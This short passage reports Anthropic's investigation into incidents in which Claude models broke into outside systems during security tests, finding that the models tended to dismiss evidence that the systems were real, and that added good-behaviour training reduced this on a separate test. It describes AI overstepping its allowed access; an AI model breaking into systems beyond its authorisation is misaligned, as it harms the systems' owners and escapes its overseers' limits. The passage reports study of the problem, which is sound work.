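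Anthropic suspected that flawed environments had also contributed to real incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests. It later investigated and found no single cause in training. The models had tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real. This kind of biased reasoning also appeared in reinforcement learning transcripts, but it did not become more common as training went on. Adding more tasks designed to teach good behaviour reduced it on a separate test.
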